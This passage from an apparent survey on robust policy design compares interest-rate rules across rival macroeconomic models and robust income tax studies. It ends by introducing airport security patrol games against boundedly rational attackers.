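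Another option is to train on several economic models and test on one left out of training. *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (2026) sets out an experiment like this, in which language models learn to choose policies in dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, the standard macroeconomic models in which households and firms plan ahead under random shocks. One of its hypotheses is that training on several models will make policies more robust in unfamiliar simulators but "cannot remove model misspecification". A separately built model is a harder test than a disturbed copy of the training simulator, because its builders may have made different assumptions about how people form expectations and respond to policy.

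## Interest-rate rules tested across rival models of expectations

Economists have tested policies on separately built models since the 1980s, mostly to help central banks. A central bank may have several models of the same economy, built by economists who disagreed about how people form expectations. The policy being tested is usually an interest-rate rule, a formula that sets the short-term interest rate according to inflation and the state of the economy.

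Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, scored interest-rate rules on three models of the United States economy. They borrow the economist Patrick Minford's image of a policy committee whose members each believe in a different model. A robust rule may be no member's first choice, but it gives acceptable results in every member's model.

### What people expect in each model

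In the forward-looking model, people know how the economy works and how the central bank will behave, and they act on their forecasts. Inflation this quarter depends on the inflation people expect next quarter, and spending depends on expected future spending and on interest rates. If the bank credibly promises to raise rates next year, households cut spending today. Past inflation has no direct influence, so inflation lasts only as long as the shocks that cause it.

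In the backward-looking model, people expect inflation to continue much as it has over the past year. The weights on the last four quarters of inflation add up to one, so inflation stays where it is until a boom or a slump moves it. Promises about future interest rates have no effect, and an actual change in rates takes several years to have its full effect. In the forward-looking model, a rise of one percentage point in the real interest rate (the rate minus inflation) immediately lowers output by 1.59 per cent if expectations of future output stay the same. In the backward-looking model, output responds to the average real rate over four quarters, and a one-point rise in that average lowers output by 0.1 per cent in the following quarter.

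The third model mixes the two views. People forecast correctly, but habits make households slow to change their spending, and overlapping contracts tie current prices to past ones. Households that follow a rule of thumb instead of planning ahead account for 26 per cent of consumption.

### The loss function and the rule

Levin and Williams score each rule by the loss

L = Var(inflation) + λ Var(output gap) + φ Var(change in the interest rate),

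where Var is the variance over the long run and the output gap is the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain. The weight λ represents how much the bank cares about steady output compared with steady inflation, and φ represents its dislike of abrupt changes in interest rates. They tried four values of λ from 0 to 2 and three values of φ from 0.1 to 1.

The appropriate λ is uncertain because it depends on how people set prices. Levin and Williams cite derivations from household welfare that give a λ of about 0.01 if firms change their prices at random intervals and about 1 if contracts last for a fixed time. They still used the same λ in all three models, so their comparison reflects only disagreement about how the economy behaves, not about goals.

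Leaving out constants, the main rule is

i(t) = ρ i(t−1) + (1−ρ) p(t) + α p(t) + β y(t),

where i(t) is the interest rate in quarter t, p(t) is average inflation over the latest four quarters and y(t) is the output gap. The bank chooses three numbers. α and β set how strongly it responds to inflation and output, and ρ sets how closely it sticks to last quarter's rate. When ρ is 0, last quarter's rate doesn't matter. When ρ is 1, inflation and output determine the change in the rate instead of its level, which economists call a first-difference rule. When ρ is above 1, the rule is "super-inertial", and any departure of the rate from normal tends to feed on itself.

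### How rules fail in other models

The table shows results for λ = 0.5 and φ = 0.5. The last three columns give the percentage by which each rule's loss exceeds the lowest loss that any policy, however complicated, could achieve in that model.

| Model used to choose the rule | ρ | α | β | Forward-looking | Mixed | Backward-looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 5 | 53 | unstable |
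| Mixed | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 21 | 9 | 207 |
| Backward-looking | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 41 | 25 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 20 | 13 | 10 |
| All three, minimax | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 22 | 9 | 87 |

For scale, Levin and Williams calculate that, with λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, the loss in the United States was about 125 per cent higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. They suggest that an excess loss of 25 or even 50 per cent might be satisfactory, but one much above 100 per cent would be unacceptable.

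Every rule chosen for the forward-looking model made the backward-looking one unstable, whatever the values of λ and φ. With ρ = 1.5, an interest rate one point above normal rises to 1.5 points above normal the next quarter and to more than five points after a year, unless inflation or output falls enough to pull it back. In the forward-looking model, people foresee this escalation and immediately cut spending and prices, so the bank rarely has to carry it out. In the backward-looking model, nobody reacts in advance, so the rate keeps climbing before the earlier rises have had much effect, and the economy never stabilizes.

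The rule is therefore overfitted to people who understand and believe the bank's threat. Rules chosen for the backward-looking model still worked in the other two models because they don't depend on such beliefs.

A rule made robust to small errors in one model can still perform badly in another. Levin and Williams discuss work by Marc Giannoni, who started from the forward-looking model and allowed for statistical uncertainty in its parameters. His robust rules adjusted the interest rate even more persistently than the best rule that ignores this uncertainty, and such rules make the backward-looking model unstable. Alexei Onatski and James Stock started from the backward-looking model and considered only rules with ρ = 0, which perform poorly in the other two models.

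Sargent foresaw this limitation in 1999. Disturbing the shocks that hit a model does not change how they spread through the economy. The central bank in the previous section's example had the same problem when people responded to it more strongly than expected. Levin and Williams consider uncertainty about which model to use much larger than the statistical uncertainty within any one model.

### One rule for all three models

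Next, Levin and Williams used Bayesian averaging over the ensemble, giving each of the three models a probability of one third and searching for the values of ρ, α and β that minimize the average loss. With λ = 0.5, the average loss was at most 15 per cent above the best attainable, and no single model's loss was more than 21 per cent above. With λ = 1 or 2, the average loss was 16 to 24 per cent above the best attainable.

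These results also make the choice of prior less important. The equal-weight rule in the table comes within 20 per cent of the lowest attainable loss in every model, so its average loss is within 20 per cent of the lowest attainable average whatever probabilities the committee gives the models. Members could therefore accept the rule even if they disagreed completely about which model is right.

The rule did much worse when the bank put no weight on output (λ = 0). Its average loss was then 57 to 75 per cent above the best attainable, and its loss in the forward-looking model was more than double the best.

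Levin and Williams then tested the equal-weight rules in five models that they hadn't used to choose them. With λ above 0, the excess losses ranged from 3 to 68 per cent. They were smallest, at 3 to 14 per cent, in a model that closely resembles the backward-looking one, and ranged from 42 to 62 per cent in a model maintained by Federal Reserve staff. Levin and Williams describe the performance as reasonable but not stellar. Choosing rules with the ensemble prevented disasters in the new models, but the excess losses were often two or three times as large as in the three original models. A rule's score on the ensemble used to choose it therefore overstates how well it will do in other models.

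### What the worst case costs

The minimax rule minimizes the largest of the three losses. When λ and φ are 0.5, the lowest achievable loss is 15.0 in the mixed model, compared with 8.2 in the forward-looking model and 8.7 in the backward-looking one. The mixed model's economy is volatile under any policy, so this model largely determines which rule is chosen.

At these weights, the equal-weight rule has a loss of 17.0 in the mixed model and 9.6 in the backward-looking one. The minimax rule reduces the loss in the mixed model by 0.6, to 16.4, but raises it in the backward-looking model by 6.8, also to 16.4. Averaged over the three models, the minimax rule's loss is about 34 per cent above the best attainable, compared with 14 per cent for the equal-weight rule and 24 per cent for the rule designed for the backward-looking model.

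The pattern was similar at the other positive values of λ, where minimax losses in the backward-looking model were 78 to 116 per cent above the best. With λ = 0, minimax did better than averaging in the backward-looking model when φ was 0.5 or 1, but worse when φ was 0.1.

Measuring regret instead of loss would keep the mixed model's volatility from dominating the choice. From the figures above, the equal-weight rule's largest regret is 2.0, in the mixed model, while the minimax rule's is 7.7, in the backward-looking model. Levin and Williams didn't search for the minimax-regret rule. Barlevy (2010) reported in *Robustness and Macroeconomic Policy* that other economists had used this criterion but macroeconomists had not yet done so.

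*Insurance policies for monetary policy in the euro area*, a study of four euro-area models, found that minimax gave the greatest protection for a moderate loss in performance, but it had three drawbacks. The prior that would justify the minimax policy puts heavy weight on the model with the highest baseline losses. Small changes in their coefficients harm minimax policies more than Bayesian ones. The minimax approach also has no way to use new evidence about which model is right.

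The first drawback is a version of Sims's objection that the implied prior may make no sense. The second appears in the table above, where the minimax rule and the rule for the mixed model have the same coefficients to one decimal place. In the backward-looking model, one rule's loss is 87 per cent above the best and the other's is 207 per cent above it. A bank that adopted the published coefficients could not know which loss to expect.

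### Fault tolerance

How well a compromise policy works depends on how quickly each model's loss grows as the policy moves away from that model's optimum. Levin and Williams call a model fault tolerant if its loss stays nearly flat around the best policy. They took the term from engineering, where it describes a system that keeps working when a part fails.

Suppose that two models, A and B, disagree by a distance D about the best value of a single coefficient, and that being a distance d from the best value adds a·d² to the loss in A and b·d² to the loss in B. With equal weights, the best compromise adds a total of

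D² · ab / (a + b)

to the two losses. If a = b = 1 and D = 2, the total is 2. If B is ten times more tolerant, so that b = 0.1, the total falls to about 0.36, and the compromise moves close to A's best value. The total is always less than D² times the smaller of a and b, so one tolerant model is enough to make agreement cheap even if the other is very demanding. If both are demanding, any compromise is costly. In the extreme case, no value of the coefficient keeps both models stable, and there is no acceptable compromise at all.

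Levin and Williams checked each of the rule's three coefficients in this way, changing one while holding the others at their best values. With λ = 1 and φ = 0.5, all three models were tolerant over a wide range. The main restrictions were that ρ must not exceed about 0.75, because of the backward-looking model, and that α must not be too large, because of the mixed one. A poorly chosen coefficient did little harm partly because its effects offset each other. For example, responding too strongly to inflation makes output and interest rates more variable but inflation less so.

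When λ is 0, steadier output no longer makes up for worse results elsewhere, and the best value of β, the response to output, differs sharply between the models. In the backward-looking model, the bank can lower inflation only by lowering output, so it has to respond strongly to output even if it doesn't care about output for its own sake. In the other two, it can influence inflation through expectations and does best when it almost ignores the output gap. The best policy in the forward-looking model with λ = 0 and φ = 0.1 keeps inflation very steady but lets the output gap fluctuate with a standard deviation of 12 per cent, and it performs well in few other models.

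Robustness therefore depends on the objective as well as on the models. Levin and Williams tested no values of λ between 0 and 0.5, so their results don't show where in that range the compromise fails. This gap matters because one of the two welfare derivations gives a λ of about 0.01.

Levin and Williams acknowledge that checking one coefficient at a time can also miss combinations that are harmful together. They use this method to understand a compromise, and a full search over all three coefficients to find one.

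### Simple and complicated rules

A rule with more terms can always do at least as well in the model used to choose it, but the extra terms may fit details that other models don't share. Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested this on four models of the American economy. A first-difference rule taken from any one of the models performed close to the best in the other three. More complicated rules, which responded to more variables or to older data, brought almost no benefit in the model they were tuned to and typically did poorly in the others.

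All four of those models assume that people forecast rationally. Sargent suggested that the good results might reflect how similar the models were. The backward-looking model supports his view, since first-difference rules generally make it unstable. The 1999 finding that simple rules transfer better has held up, but the rule that Levin and colleagues recommended fails once the ensemble includes a model in which people look only at the past.

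In the 2003 study, Levin and Williams also added three terms to the equal-weight rule. This lowered the average excess loss by at most one percentage point when λ was 0.5 or 1. A rule chosen for its average performance across several models can't be tuned to the details of any one of them, so the extra terms help little.

Removing the response to last quarter's interest rate, by setting ρ to 0, was more harmful. With λ = 1 and φ = 1, it raised the average excess loss from 16 to 39 per cent. When spending depends on long-term interest rates, a persistent policy moves those rates with smaller changes in the short-term rate, because people expect the changes to last. An intermediate value of ρ keeps some of this benefit without destabilizing the backward-looking model.

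### Why doubt need not mean caution

Many central bankers associate uncertainty with moving gradually. The idea goes back to a 1967 paper by the economist William Brainard, which Barlevy (2009), in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, explains with a simple model. A bank wants to keep a variable y, such as the deviation of inflation from its target, at zero:

y = x − (k + e) r + u.

Here x is a disturbance that the bank can see, r is its response, k is the average effect of the response, e is the error in that estimate and u is outside noise. If e has mean zero and variance s², the expected value of y² is

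(x − kr)² + s²r² + Var(u).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = x / (k + s²/k).

With k = 1, a bank that is certain of its effect (s = 0) offsets the whole disturbance, and one with s = 0.5 offsets 80 per cent of it. A stronger response would make the outcome more variable, so the bank accepts missing its target on average in return for a steadier result. Uncertainty about u does not change the bank's response, because it adds the same amount to the loss whatever the bank does.

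Early applications of robust control, including Sargent's and Giannoni's, found instead that uncertain policymakers react more strongly. Some readers concluded that planning for the worst case makes policy aggressive. Barlevy argues that the difference comes mostly from what the policymaker is unsure about, and shows this by applying minimax to Brainard's problem.

If the bank knows only the lowest and highest values e can take, and the effect of its response, k + e, is certainly positive, its minimax response is x divided by the sum of k and the midpoint of those two values. With k = 1 and e between −0.5 and 0.5, the bank responds with x, just as it would with no uncertainty. If e lies between −0.5 and 1, it responds with only 0.8 times x, because doing too much is the greater risk. If e lies between −0.8 and 0.4, the greater risk is doing too little, so it responds with 1.25 times x.

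The minimax bank does nothing if its response could have even a slightly negative effect, so its policy can change suddenly. A bank that believes the effect lies between 0.01 and 1.99 responds fully to the disturbance, which lowers its worst possible loss by only 2 per cent compared with doing nothing. If the lower limit becomes −0.01, a full response would raise the worst loss by 2 per cent, so the bank stops responding. Yet if the true effect is 1, stopping raises the loss from zero (apart from the noise) to x². Barlevy thinks even fairly pessimistic policymakers might prefer another criterion in this case.

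Other kinds of doubt favour a stronger response under both criteria. In an example that Barlevy adapts from Sargent, the bank must respond before it sees the current disturbance, and it doesn't know how much of last period's disturbance will persist. A bank that knew the persistence was 0.7 would offset 70 per cent of last period's disturbance. If the bank knows only that the persistence lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the minimax bank offsets about 77 per cent, and a bank that averages over equal probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 offsets even more, about 82 per cent. Both respond more strongly because persistent disturbances grow larger over time, so reacting too little to them does more harm than reacting too much to short-lived ones.

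Giannoni's bank has goals for both output and inflation, but is unsure how much output it must give up to lower inflation. In the worst case it must give up a lot, so the robust bank protects output more aggressively and lets inflation move further from its target.

### Recent work with larger ensembles

In the Bank of Finland discussion paper *Beyond one-size-fits-all*, Dück and Verona (2025) looked for interest-rate rules that work across a broad range of models. Their robust rules respond significantly less aggressively than rules designed for a single model. They find that ignoring model uncertainty can greatly worsen a rule's performance, while guarding against it sacrifices relatively little. An earlier policy brief, *Monetary policy rules: model uncertainty meets design limits*, reports that the coefficients that worked best across a set of US models were well below the average of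 those that worked best in each model alone.

Levin and Williams's figures show the same pattern. In the table above, the three single-model rules average about 1.27 for α and 1.07 for β, whereas the equal-weight rule uses 0.7 and 0.8. A likely reason is that too strong a response can make at least one model unstable, which raises the loss far more than a response that is somewhat too weak. Averaging the policies that work best in each model is therefore a poor substitute for choosing a policy by its average score across the models.

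Hecker, Jang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital that regulators make banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. They designed rules for the buffer using twelve models with banking sectors. In *All models are wrong but all can be useful* (2025), Deák, Levine and colleagues extended the method by weighting each model according to how well it forecasts. They found that this worked better than standard Bayesian model averaging, which assumes that one of the models is true. Their weights are less arbitrary than equal ones, but they favour models that predict the economy well under past policies, which leaves them open to the Lucas critique.

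The Federal Reserve considered these questions in its 2025 review of monetary policy. A background paper for its policy committee, *Monetary Policy, Uncertainty, and Communications* (Garga, Herbst and colleagues, 2025), concludes that no simple rule gives low expected losses in all settings. It illustrates this with two rules in a model where households and firms forecast from past statistical patterns. The simulation starts with high inflation and low unemployment. If the economy develops as expected, a rule that puts a weight of ρ = 0.85 on the previous interest rate does better than one that ignores it. If a recession arrives instead, the second rule does better because it cuts rates faster.

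A rule that guards against one kind of uncertainty can be more vulnerable to another. Levin and Williams assumed that the central bank observes everything accurately, but in practice it has to estimate the output gap and the normal level of interest rates, and its estimates are often wrong. Garga and colleagues note that first-difference rules avoid some of these errors because they leave out the quantities the bank can't observe. But those rules respond slowly when the outlook changes quickly, and they fail in the backward-looking model.

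Garga and colleagues also review research on uncertain expectations, which generally supports a forceful response to inflation. If people might come to expect whatever inflation they have recently seen, a central bank that lets inflation drift far from its target risks missing the target for a long time. Dück and Verona find that robust rules are less aggressive, but the two findings are compatible because the models in their ensemble differ in many ways besides persistence.

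The review also describes a simulation in which a bank revises its beliefs as events unfold. The bank initially thinks a recession is likely and keeps interest rates low. As it gradually learns that no recession is coming, it raises rates above the path it would have followed had it known from the start, because it has to correct the effects of its earlier low rates. Its rate is then higher than any weighted average of the best paths for the recession and no-recession scenarios.

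## Income tax schedules under three kinds of doubt

Levin and Williams compared whole models of the economy. Economists who design income taxes more often keep one model and doubt a particular part of it, and the tax they recommend depends heavily on which part they doubt. *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness* (Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl, 2020) averages over beliefs about how strongly people respond to taxes, and arrives at higher rates on high incomes. *Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity* (Bhandari, Borovička and Yao, 2025) plans for the worst case for how many high earners there are, and arrives at lower rates on high incomes. *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation* (Vairo, 2025) plans for the worst case for what work people can find, and concludes that marginal rates should never fall as income rises.

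### Redistribution and the incentive to work

James Mirrlees set out the standard problem in 1971. A government wants to move money from people who can earn a lot to people who can't, but it sees only what people earn, not what they could earn. If it taxes high incomes heavily, able people work less and there is less to redistribute.

If the elasticity of taxable income, e, is 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in the share of each extra dollar that people keep raises their taxable income by 0.5 per cent.

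Suppose the government slightly raises the marginal rate on a narrow band of incomes around y. People in the band have less reason to earn, so some income disappears. Everyone above the band pays a little more tax, but the reward for their next dollar of income stays the same. Under the best schedule, the loss and the gain cancel out. Leaving aside any effect of wealth on how much people work, this gives

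T′(y) / (1 − T′(y)) = ∫ (1 − g(z)) h(z) dz / (e · y · h(y)).

Here T′(y) is the marginal rate, h(y) is the density of people at income y, and the integral runs over all incomes above y. The weight g(z) is the value of an extra dollar to someone who earns z, compared with a dollar of public money. The Saez taxes in the AI Economist experiments come from a formula of this kind.

High incomes roughly follow a Pareto distribution, so the fraction of people above a high threshold who earn more than twice that threshold is about the same wherever the threshold is set. If the distribution's parameter a is 1.5, that fraction is about 35 per cent. When society puts no weight on an extra dollar for the very rich, the formula gives a top rate of 1/(1 + a·e). With e = 0.25, this is 73 per cent, the figure that Peter Diamond and Emmanuel Saez reached in 2011. With e = 1, it is 40 per cent. If high earners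 thin out much faster than in a Pareto distribution, the top rate falls to zero, because there is hardly anyone further up to collect from.

### Averaging over beliefs about the elasticity

Economists know little about how people respond to taxes over decades. Lockwood and colleagues cite Diamond and Saez, who treat 0.57 as a conservative upper bound for e, and Seth Giertz, who estimates 0.78 to 1.46. Lockwood and colleagues also ran a pilot survey that asked nine public finance economists to assign probabilities to six ranges of values of e, assuming people have at least 30 years to respond. On average, the economists gave a 34 per cent probability to values between 0.3 and 0.5, and 12 per cent to values above 1. The mean value of e was 0.57.

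Researchers usually calculate the best tax for a single estimate of e, then check how much it changes under other values. Lockwood and colleagues argue that this helps journal referees more than policymakers, because the checks seldom change the recommended policy. They instead apply Bayesian averaging to the whole distribution of e, although they call the resulting schedule robust.

Compared with the best schedule for e = 0.57, averaging raises marginal rates on incomes above $100,000 by 5 to 7 percentage points. Average tax rates rise by 3 to 4 points on high incomes. Average rates on low incomes fall by 1 to 5 points when the budget has to balance only in expectation.

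A simpler example in the paper, with a flat tax and two kinds of earner, shows why doubt about e raises the rates. The elasticity e is 0.1 with a probability of 70 per cent and 1.1 with a probability of 30 per cent, so its mean is 0.4. The best rate for a certain elasticity of 0.4 is 42.9 per cent, but averaging over the two possible values gives 47.2 per cent. If the government raised the rate to 47.2 per cent from its current level of about 17 per cent, incomes would fall by about 4 per cent if e were 0.1 and by about 39 per cent if e were 1.1. Much less income would then remain in the high-elasticity case, so that case counts for less when the rate is set. Weighted by the remaining income, the average elasticity is about 0.31, which justifies a higher rate than 0.4 would. The flat-tax example in the section on criteria works the same way: averaging gave a rate of 0.705, while the best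 rate for the mean elasticity is 0.625.

A schedule with many brackets strengthens the effect at the top. If people turn out to be very responsive to taxes, few will still have high incomes, so a high top rate distorts little. If they are unresponsive, many will still be in the top brackets and the high rate will raise a lot of money.

This reasoning assumes that the reform raises taxes. Lockwood and colleagues point out that if current rates were above the best ones, a reform would lower them, and a high elasticity would then mean higher incomes instead of lower ones. The same doubt about e would then lower the recommended rate.

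The estimated gain depends on whether the government must balance its budget when revenue differs from the forecast. If it can run a surplus under some elasticities and a deficit under others, averaging adds 0.7 per cent of consumption, or $138 billion a year. If it must balance the budget whatever the elasticity turns out to be, by adjusting the grant it pays to everyone, the gain is 0.2 per cent, or $37 billion.

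Part of the larger figure comes from unspent revenue, not from marginal rates. In that comparison, the schedule designed for e = 0.57 pays a grant of $22,353, the amount its revenue would cover if e were exactly 0.57. The same tax rates could on average fund a grant of about $22,650, based on the revenues that Lockwood and colleagues report for each elasticity. The schedule chosen by averaging pays $22,733, so about $300 of the $380 difference between the two grants is money that the first schedule would collect but not spend.

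The $37 billion is therefore the better guide to what averaging adds, and that gain comes with some risk. When the budget must always balance, averaging does better than the single-estimate schedule if e is low but worse if e is very high, because revenue then falls short and the grant shrinks. The loss is largest at e = 1.5.

Lockwood and colleagues published the study in 2021 in *Tax Policy and the Economy*. They present it as a demonstration of a method that other policy fields could use, and call the expected gains modest. Bhandari and colleagues cite a later paper by Minsu Chang and Chunzan Wu that also averages over uncertain parameters and finds that doubt makes the best tax more progressive.

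### Doubting how many high earners there are

Bhandari and colleagues apply the robust control of Hansen and Sargent to the distribution of productivity, meaning how much people can earn per hour. Their government has a nominal distribution f and guards against any distribution f̃ that is close to it. It solves

max over T, min over f̃, of Ẽ[ψU] + V(Ẽ[T]), subject to E[m log m] ≤ κ,

where U is a person's utility, ψ is the weight the government gives it, V is the value of public spending, and Ẽ is an average under f̃. The ratio m = f̃/f shows how much more or less common each type of person is than the government thought. The quantity E[m log m], called relative entropy, is small when it would take a lot of data to distinguish f̃ from f. A larger κ means more doubt.

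For people whose own welfare gets no weight, the worst case is

m = constant × exp(−μT/θ),

where T is the tax a person pays, μ is the value of a dollar of revenue, and θ falls as doubt increases. The worst distribution therefore has fewer of the people who pay the most tax. Suppose it halves the number of people who pay a million dollars, relative to people who pay nothing. It then divides the number who pay ten million by about a thousand. Such people are so rare to begin with that removing them hardly shows up in the data, but the government loses a great deal of money.

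However small the doubt, this eventually turns a Pareto tail into a thin tail, and the top marginal rate falls to zero. The rate falls slowly, by about two-thirds for each tenfold increase in income at very high incomes.

Bhandari and colleagues decide how much doubt is reasonable by imagining a government that sets its taxes for five years. They fitted distributions to American incomes for each year from 1966 to 2015 and, for every five-year window, found the smallest κ that covers all five years. Their main results use the lowest of these values. Marginal rates on below-average incomes hardly change. Rates on higher incomes peak at 57.5 per cent for people who earn 7.5 times the average, and then decline.

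| What the government doubts | Marginal rate at 100 times average income | Limit at the very top |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 70% | 71% |
| the number of high earners | 41% | 0% |
| the number of high earners, but sure of a Pareto tail | 59% | 58% |
| how strongly high earners respond | 24% | 14% |

The zero rate in the second row applies to incomes that almost nobody has, since the rate is still 41 per cent at 100 times the average. It also depends on how the government measures the distance between distributions. The third row uses a different measure, under which the worst case keeps a Pareto tail, as real incomes have always had. Doubt then lowers the top rate by about 14 percentage points, but not to zero. In a 2024 version of the paper, Bhandari and colleagues presented the zero rate as a proven result that requires only minimal uncertainty. In the introduction to the 2025 version, they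 write that top rates approach zero "in special cases", although they state the result as strongly as before in the abstract.

The lower rates raise output by about 2 per cent, but transfers to the poorest households fall by about 8 per cent. If the nominal distribution is right, the government also runs a surplus worth 3.2 per cent of all income, because it budgeted for fewer high earners than there are. Per person, that surplus is about as large as the cut in the transfer. A government that could raise the transfer once the money arrived would therefore undo much of the harm to the poor. The model leaves out this possibility because it covers only a single period.

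### Doubting how high earners respond

In the last row of the table, the doubt is again about the elasticity. Bhandari and colleagues trust the distribution of productivity and start from the survey by Lockwood and colleagues, but they allow elasticity to vary with productivity in the worst case. The most responsive people are then the highest earners, who pay most of the tax. Bhandari and colleagues set the degree of doubt so that the worst-case elasticity of people who earn about $5 million matches an estimate of 2.6 to 3.0 from a Californian tax rise in 2012. Incomes look almost the same under the nominal and worst-case models, so the government couldn't tell from income records alone which one is true.

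Using the same survey, Lockwood and colleagues found that doubt about the elasticity raises top rates. Both results can hold because they have different starting points. Lockwood and colleagues compare a single known elasticity with a spread of possible values, while Bhandari and colleagues take the spread as given and ask what happens if its shape is wrong at the top. When Bhandari and colleagues calculated all three schedules in one model, the top rate rose when they replaced the known elasticity with a spread, and fell when they added doubt about the spread's shape.

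Both the criterion and what is uncertain change between the two steps. Lockwood and colleagues treat the elasticity as uncertain but assume it is the same for rich and poor. If they had given a high probability to cases where the rich respond more, averaging could have lowered the top rate too.

The 14 per cent in the table is also for a country that starts with no income tax. When Bhandari and colleagues start from a flat tax of 35 per cent, the top rate settles at 35 per cent. The government is unsure how people will respond to a change. If it plans to raise the top rate, the worst case is that high earners respond strongly. If it plans to cut the rate, the worst case is that they hardly respond, so the cut only loses money. A doubtful government therefore has reason to stay near the tax it already has.

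Bhandari and colleagues conclude that uncertainty calls for more caution in taxing high incomes, because so much revenue comes from a few people who are hard to measure. They leave business owners and wealth taxes, which matter a lot at the top, to future work.

### Doubting what work people can find

In Mirrlees's model, a given amount of work by a given person produces a definite income. Vairo allows for uncertain incomes, as in freelance work, jobs with bonuses or starting a business. The government in her model knows some of the options open to each worker and how these vary across the population. It can't rule out any other option, including gambles, so it looks for the tax with the best worst case over everything workers might be able to do.

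Gambles matter because, whenever marginal rates fall with income, a gamble that leaves average income unchanged lowers a person's expected tax bill. Suppose the tax is 50 per cent on the first $100 of income and nothing above that. A worker in a safe job that pays $100 keeps $50. If the worker instead takes a gamble that pays $200 or nothing with equal probability, average income is still $100, but the worker keeps $75 on average and the tax office collects $25 instead of $50.

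The worst gamble for the government is one that barely tempts the worker. With a one-in-three chance of $200, the worker's average take-home pay is $50, the same as in the safe job, and expected revenue is under $17. Vairo proves that when workers could conceivably do better than their known options, the worst case always leaves them with no more than those options guaranteed and, within that limit, gives the government as little as possible.

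Vairo finds that a progressive schedule, meaning one whose marginal rates never fall as income rises, is always among the best, however much the government values redistribution and however productivity is distributed. A flat tax counts as progressive under this definition. The result holds because people can't lower their expected tax by gambling under such a schedule.

Her argument extends a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll about employment contracts. In his model, an employer knows only some of the things a worker could do and wants the contract with the highest guaranteed profit. That contract is linear, meaning it pays the worker a fixed share of output. The worker then can't increase their expected pay without also increasing the employer's expected profit.

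A flat tax gives a government the same kind of guarantee. Suppose the rate is 25 per cent and a known job pays $100 but takes effort that the worker values at $20. The worker keeps $75 and is $55 better off than with no job. Any other option that tempts the worker must pay at least $55 after tax on average, which means at least $73.33 before tax. The government can therefore count on an average of at least $18.33, whatever the worker does.

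In general, if a known job pays y for effort worth φ, a flat rate τ guarantees revenue of

τ (y − φ/(1 − τ)),

which is highest when τ = 1 − √(φ/y). In the example, this is 55 per cent. The formula contains no elasticity, because the worst case already covers every way the worker might respond.

For a worker who could earn $200 with the same effort, the best flat rate is 68 per cent. The government would like to tax this worker at a higher rate, but it can't tell which workers are more productive. A schedule with rising marginal rates partly achieves this, because more productive workers have higher expected incomes even in the worst case. Differences between workers can therefore make the best schedule strictly progressive instead of flat. How steeply rates should rise depends on the details of the economy.

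Vairo's result also overturns a well-known argument for a zero top rate. In the standard model, if productivity has an upper limit, a government gains by cutting the marginal rate to zero just above the highest income, because the top earner works more and nobody else changes their behaviour. In her model, the cut makes marginal rates fall at the top, and high earners may respond by gambling.

She derives a reform that needs no knowledge of workers' options. The government plots take-home pay against income and replaces the curve with the lowest concave curve that lies on or above it. If $200 is the highest possible income, the example's tax of 50 per cent up to a threshold and nothing above it becomes a flat tax of 25 per cent. For the worker with the safe job, guaranteed take-home pay rises from $50 to $75 and worst-case revenue rises from under $17 to $25. But if the safe job is the worker's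 only option and the feared gambles don't exist, revenue falls from $50 to $25.

The argument also assumes that workers care only about their average income. Workers who dislike risk would turn down many of these gambles even if gambling reduced their tax. Vairo presents her model as a benchmark for a government that knows little about how workers respond. She doesn't claim that fear of the worst case explains why real governments use progressive taxes. She also argues that falling marginal rates would encourage gambling even if the government used averaging instead of maxmin.

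### Why the worst-case studies disagree

Bhandari and colleagues use maxmin and find that marginal rates should fall at the top. Vairo also uses maxmin but finds that they should never fall. Bhandari and colleagues allow for the government being wrong about how many productive people there are, but they assume that a person of given productivity chooses how much to work and earns a definite income, so nobody can gamble. Vairo allows for gambling but assumes that the government knows how workers' known options are distributed, so it can't be wrong about the number of productive people.

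Each schedule is therefore vulnerable to the other study's worst case. In Bhandari and colleagues' main schedule, marginal rates fall once income passes 7.5 times the average, which is where Vairo's workers would start to gamble. A steeply progressive schedule could be optimal in Vairo's model but lose much of its revenue if there were fewer high earners than expected.

The criterion explains less of the disagreement than the kind of uncertainty does. Vairo uses maxmin, as Bhandari and colleagues do, but comes down on the opposite side from them and on the same side as Lockwood and colleagues, who use averaging. This supports Sims's complaint that the choice of uncertainties to study deserves more attention than it gets. The same would apply to adversarial training. If the adversary can only remove high earners, the planner will learn to lower top rates, and if the adversary can only offer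 workers new gambles, the planner will learn to avoid rates that fall as income rises.

None of the three studies combines these doubts, but their results are at least partly compatible. A marginal rate that levels off at the top gives high earners no tax reason to gamble, and it can still be lower than the rate a government with no doubts would set. Bhandari and colleagues' schedule for a government sure of a Pareto tail comes close to this, with a rate of about 59 per cent at both 7.5 and 100 times the average income.

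## Security patrols designed for imperfectly rational attackers

Airport police have much the same problem as a tax designer, because they commit to a patrol plan and someone else then decides how to respond. Researchers paid hundreds of people to play the attacker, and compared how well robust plans and plans based on a fitted model of human choice performed against them. The monetary and tax studies lack this comparison.

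### The patrol game

In a security game, a defender has fewer guards than targets and commits to a probability x of guarding each target. The attacker can learn these probabilities by watching, but can't tell where the guards will be on a particular day. The attacker then picks one target. If target j is attacked, the expected payoffs are

attacker: A(j) = x(j) · penalty + (1 − x(j)) · reward,

defender: D(j) = x(j) · reward + (1 − x(j)) · penalty,

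where each side has its own rewards and penalties for each target. Los Angeles International Airport has scheduled security staff with software based on such games since August 2007, and the Federal Air Marshals Service since October 2009. The Los Angeles software assumes that the attacker always picks the target with the highest expected payoff.

A small example shows the danger of that assumption. One guard protects a car park and a terminal. The attacker gains 4 at an unguarded target and loses 4 at a guarded one. The defender gains 1 by stopping an attack, but loses 1 if an attack on the car park succeeds and 9 if an attack on the terminal succeeds. Against a perfectly rational attacker, the best plan is to guard each target half the time. This makes the attacker indifferent between the targets. The usual method assumes the attacker then chooses the car park, because the defender could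 make it slightly more attractive by moving a little coverage to the terminal. The defender's expected payoff is then 0. But an attacker who doesn't notice such a small difference may well attack the terminal, which gives the defender an expected payoff of −4.

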